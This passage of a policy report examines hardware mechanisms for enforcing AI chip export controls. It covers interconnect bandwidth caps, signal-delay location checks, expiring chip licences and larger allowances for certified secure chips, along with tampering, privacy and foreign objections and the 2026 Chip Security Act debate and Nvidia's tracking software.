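In a Fixed Set, the exporter authorises a group of chips to exchange data with one another at full speed, while all connections outside the group are slow. One proposal that grew out of BIS's request caps outside connections at less than 1 gigabyte a second, far below the 2022 link limit of 600 gigabytes a second, which Nvidia met with little loss of performance. The table shows how long each kind of connection takes to copy 80 gigabytes, the contents of an H100's memory.

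| Connection | Gigabytes a second | Time to copy 80 GB |
|---|---|---|
| H100 to others in its server | 900 | 0.09 seconds |
| RTX 4090 to the rest of its computer | 64 | 1.3 seconds |
| H100 to other servers, typical | 50 | 1.6 seconds |
| Proposed cap outside the group | 1 | 80 seconds |
| Home internet line | 0.0125 | 1.8 hours |

With a group size of eight, BIS could let a hospital or software company abroad buy an H100 server without a licence. The buyer could run models of up to 640 gigabytes and would hardly notice the cap when serving text to users. But it could not later join two servers into one fast machine, and it would probably need the exporter's help to replace a faulty chip. Scientists who simulate weather across hundreds of chips would still need unrestricted ones. Ansari found no study of what cap would block frontier training while leaving this kind of research alone.

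The cap is a poor fit for gaming cards. An RTX 4090 uses the same connection for game data and for exchanging data with other cards, so a cap of 1 gigabyte a second would slow games too. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) recommends using such mechanisms mainly on data-centre chips. It prefers that chip companies make their consumer and data-centre designs more distinct, so that consumer cards need no controls.

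The cap would slow a developer training a model across many servers, but sharing updates less often would remove most of the delay. A server with eight H100s has enough memory to train a model with about 40 billion weights, at the standard 16 bytes per weight. If many such servers train copies of the model and share updates after every step, each must send about 80 gigabytes per step through connections that total 8 gigabytes a second, which takes ten seconds. If the arithmetic for a step takes five seconds, the chips are idle two thirds of the time. If the servers instead share updates once every hundred steps, using a method like DiLoCo, waiting takes up only 2% of the run. Model quality would probably suffer with hundreds of servers, but the cap would no longer be the main obstacle.

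Reinforcement learning would get around the cap more easily, because each group can run its own copy of the model and needs only an occasional update. Sending a new copy of a 400-gigabyte model to the server would take 50 seconds. A much lower cap would slow these updates, but if it were a hundredth as high, an ordinary buyer would wait over two hours to fill a single chip's memory.

CNAS suggests that exporters should be able to adjust the limits after sale, so that policy can keep up with training methods. Distributed training, for example, has matured rapidly since 2023, according to RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute*, which examines whether separate European data centres could train models together. Ansari considers caps built into the chip speculative, though a limit on the network equipment around the chips could come sooner.

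### Checking location by signal delay

No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply from a chip proves that it is nearby. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. The nearest part of China is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. Light takes about 13 milliseconds to travel there and back, so a chip that answers a Singapore server in 5 milliseconds cannot be in China. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because a busy network can also cause the delay.

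The method works less well close to a border. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from China, so a server there would need an answer within about a millisecond to show that a chip is not in China. The method also can't show who is using the chip. H100s that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia would pass every location check, which is why BIS needed a separate rule for remote access.

Location checks would not exempt any chip directly, but they could let BIS be more lenient with countries it now restricts because of smuggling. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that honest owners could use them to prove their chips had not been diverted. The checks would also have helped in the Super Micro case, in which prosecutors say the defendants showed auditors dummy servers, because a dummy has no key to sign an answer.

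The cost to a buyer is small. Ansari cites an estimate of under $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers, and rates the software version as near-term because the H100 already has a secure area that could hold the key. Buyers who keep their machines off the internet for security would have more trouble. According to ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, an Israeli report, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* concluded in September 2026 that this check was the most effective and economical way to verify location, but that it flags a chip only after it has been smuggled and cannot switch the chip off.

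### Licences that expire

Chips could enforce the limits themselves through offline licensing. The chip counts the work it does and slows down or stops when it has used up its allowance, unless the owner installs a new licence. RAND's version cuts the chip to 1% of its normal performance. An H100 in that state would have a TPP of about 158, roughly that of a phone processor. RAND compares the scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for a fee.

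With a working licence system, BIS could allow more sales to places where it fears diversion, because a smuggled chip would be useful only until its licence ran out. Buyers would have to renew on time, trust the issuer to stay in business and on good terms with the buyers' country, and accept that a mistake could halt a hospital's or bank's computers.

A licence doesn't by itself distinguish frontier training from other work, because a chip can count its own operations but can't detect whether it is one of eight or ten thousand chips working together. The regulator would therefore have to add up the licences each customer holds, and a customer with several front companies could still get around a limit.

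*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) estimates that some existing chips could support a basic version within a year through a firmware update, if they have certain common security features. Ansari describes a sturdier design that spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each controlling an essential circuit. With fewer than 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. But chipmakers would have to design them into new products, which CNAS estimated in early 2024 would take 18 months to four years. According to Ansari, the same report allows four more years for the new chips to become widespread.

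### Larger allowances for secure chips

BIS could reward these features without exempting a chip completely. The AI Diffusion Rule included a licence-free allowance of about 1,700 H100s a year for each customer. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress published on rebuilding.tech, would have cut that allowance to 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, in countries where Burga suspected smuggling, including Malaysia, Singapore and India. Chips that BIS certified as "High Security" would have kept the larger allowance.

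To get a chip certified, its maker would have to prove that BIS could regularly verify the chip's location, or that the chip became much less useful for training large models when someone misused it. In either case, tampering would have to be costly or easy to detect. Chips with location checks could qualify 60 days after the rule appeared, and those with throttling after ten months, which looks optimistic next to CNAS's estimate. BIS could withdraw a certificate if someone broke the protection.

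The smaller allowance would still spare most universities and start-ups, and it would make training much slower. At 40% of their rated speed, 200 H100s need about five months for 10^24 operations, while 1,700 need 17 days. The smaller allowance would do less against smugglers. Burga notes that a shell company costs a few thousand dollars to set up, while 1,700 H100s were worth $42.5 million. A smuggler could afford to set up nine companies instead of one, although each extra company would give investigators another chance to notice the smuggling.

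Burga points to a 2016 precedent, when BIS exempted strongly encrypted sensitive data from normal export restrictions. Cloud companies then adopted the encryption standard and advertised it. BIS also partly accepted the principle for chips in the Diffusion Rule, which required large buyers seeking their own allocation to be able to verify that chips had stayed in the approved country. That rule is gone, so Burga's amendment to it can no longer be made. The same idea could apply to the November 2026 limit on remote access, with a higher limit for data centres that use certified chips.

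Burga would not offer the larger allowance to China or Russia, because a government with physical access to the chips might defeat any protection. CNAS, by contrast, suggested in early 2024 easing the presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China as one possible reward.

### Tampering, privacy and foreign bans

CNAS accepts that commercial security features are not designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. Researchers have repeatedly found ways into Intel's SGX, for example, a protected area inside its processors. Chinese workshops already move graphics chips to new boards with modified firmware. A cap or licence would be harder for them to remove if the chip ran only software signed by its maker, but anyone who succeeded would have a large market.

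Ansari replies that the protection only needs to make tampering visible, as seals do for nuclear inspectors. This works only where inspectors can reach the chips, so it suits Malaysia better than China. On location checks, Burga argues that a smuggler who takes a chip offline draws attention to it. But a missing chip is a weak signal if honest owners often disconnect theirs. To fake a location convincingly, the smuggler would have to extract the secret key from each chip and respond to checks for thousands of them with precise timing.

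Privacy depends on what the chip reports. A signal-delay check reveals a chip's position only to within tens or hundreds of miles, and nothing about its work, according to Burga. Nvidia's tracking software collects much more, including power use, temperature and system configuration, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, a Vietnamese report. Power use and similar measurements can reveal what a data centre is doing. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training from such data with 95% accuracy, though only when nobody was trying to hide the training.

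CNAS compares two precedents for customer trust. The Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted in the 1990s to encrypt phone calls, had a back door for government officials. Apple's Secure Enclave restricts what owners can do with their iPhones, but it also protects their data and deters thieves. CNAS argues that chip controls can follow Apple's example, for instance by proving one fact about a chip's use without revealing the rest.

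Who can turn the chip off remains an open question. Ansari thinks many countries would reject a system that gave one government this power, and considers their opposition a bigger obstacle than the engineering. Some researchers suggest requiring several governments to agree before a chip stops working, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. A prepaid licence helps a little, since the chip keeps working until the allowance runs out, even if relations between the two governments collapse.

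In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and mentioned calls in Washington for tracking features. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them. A Chinese ban on chips with such features would matter little to Burga's scheme, which excludes China. The greater commercial danger is that buyers in the Gulf or South-East Asia come to prefer Chinese chips, though Huawei can't yet meet demand in China.

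### Congress and Nvidia in late 2026

The main bill on chip location, the Chip Security Act, dates from May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). By November the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). The Match Act concerns allies' sales of chipmaking equipment. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December the sponsors got the last consent they needed from a lawmaker to include all three in the final package. Both chambers must still pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century.

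The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to make exporters fit or apply a "chip security mechanism" to advanced chips sent abroad. The March text, discussed in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives the department a year to impose the requirement and counts "periodic on-site audits" as a mechanism, so the department could comply without any signal-delay checks. Rehman objects that the audits should be unannounced, because an owner who knows the date can move chips beforehand. The bill would also require chipmakers to report suspected diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

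Consumer cards could be hard to check. As introduced in 2025, the bill covered products under 3A090, which include the RTX 5090. Auditors cannot visit every owner's home, so the department would have to use software checks for these cards or justify exempting them.

The AI Overwatch Act would change the thresholds more directly, by barring sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's B200 and B300 for at least 18 months. It now also covers remote access.

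The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

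Nvidia's actions support Foster's account. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers install to monitor their chips and that estimates the chips' location partly from network delay. In November 2026 Nvidia required South-East Asian cloud companies to use the software if they want official partner status, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November it extended the requirement to specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States and promised to check sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

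The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses the same count in its study of treaty enforcement. A smuggler can also choose not to install the software, so its usefulness depends on whether Nvidia notices which chips never report.

According to ynet, Foster plans a stricter bill for early 2027 that would require a chip to have a valid licence to run. Congress would then be debating expiring licences as well as location checks.
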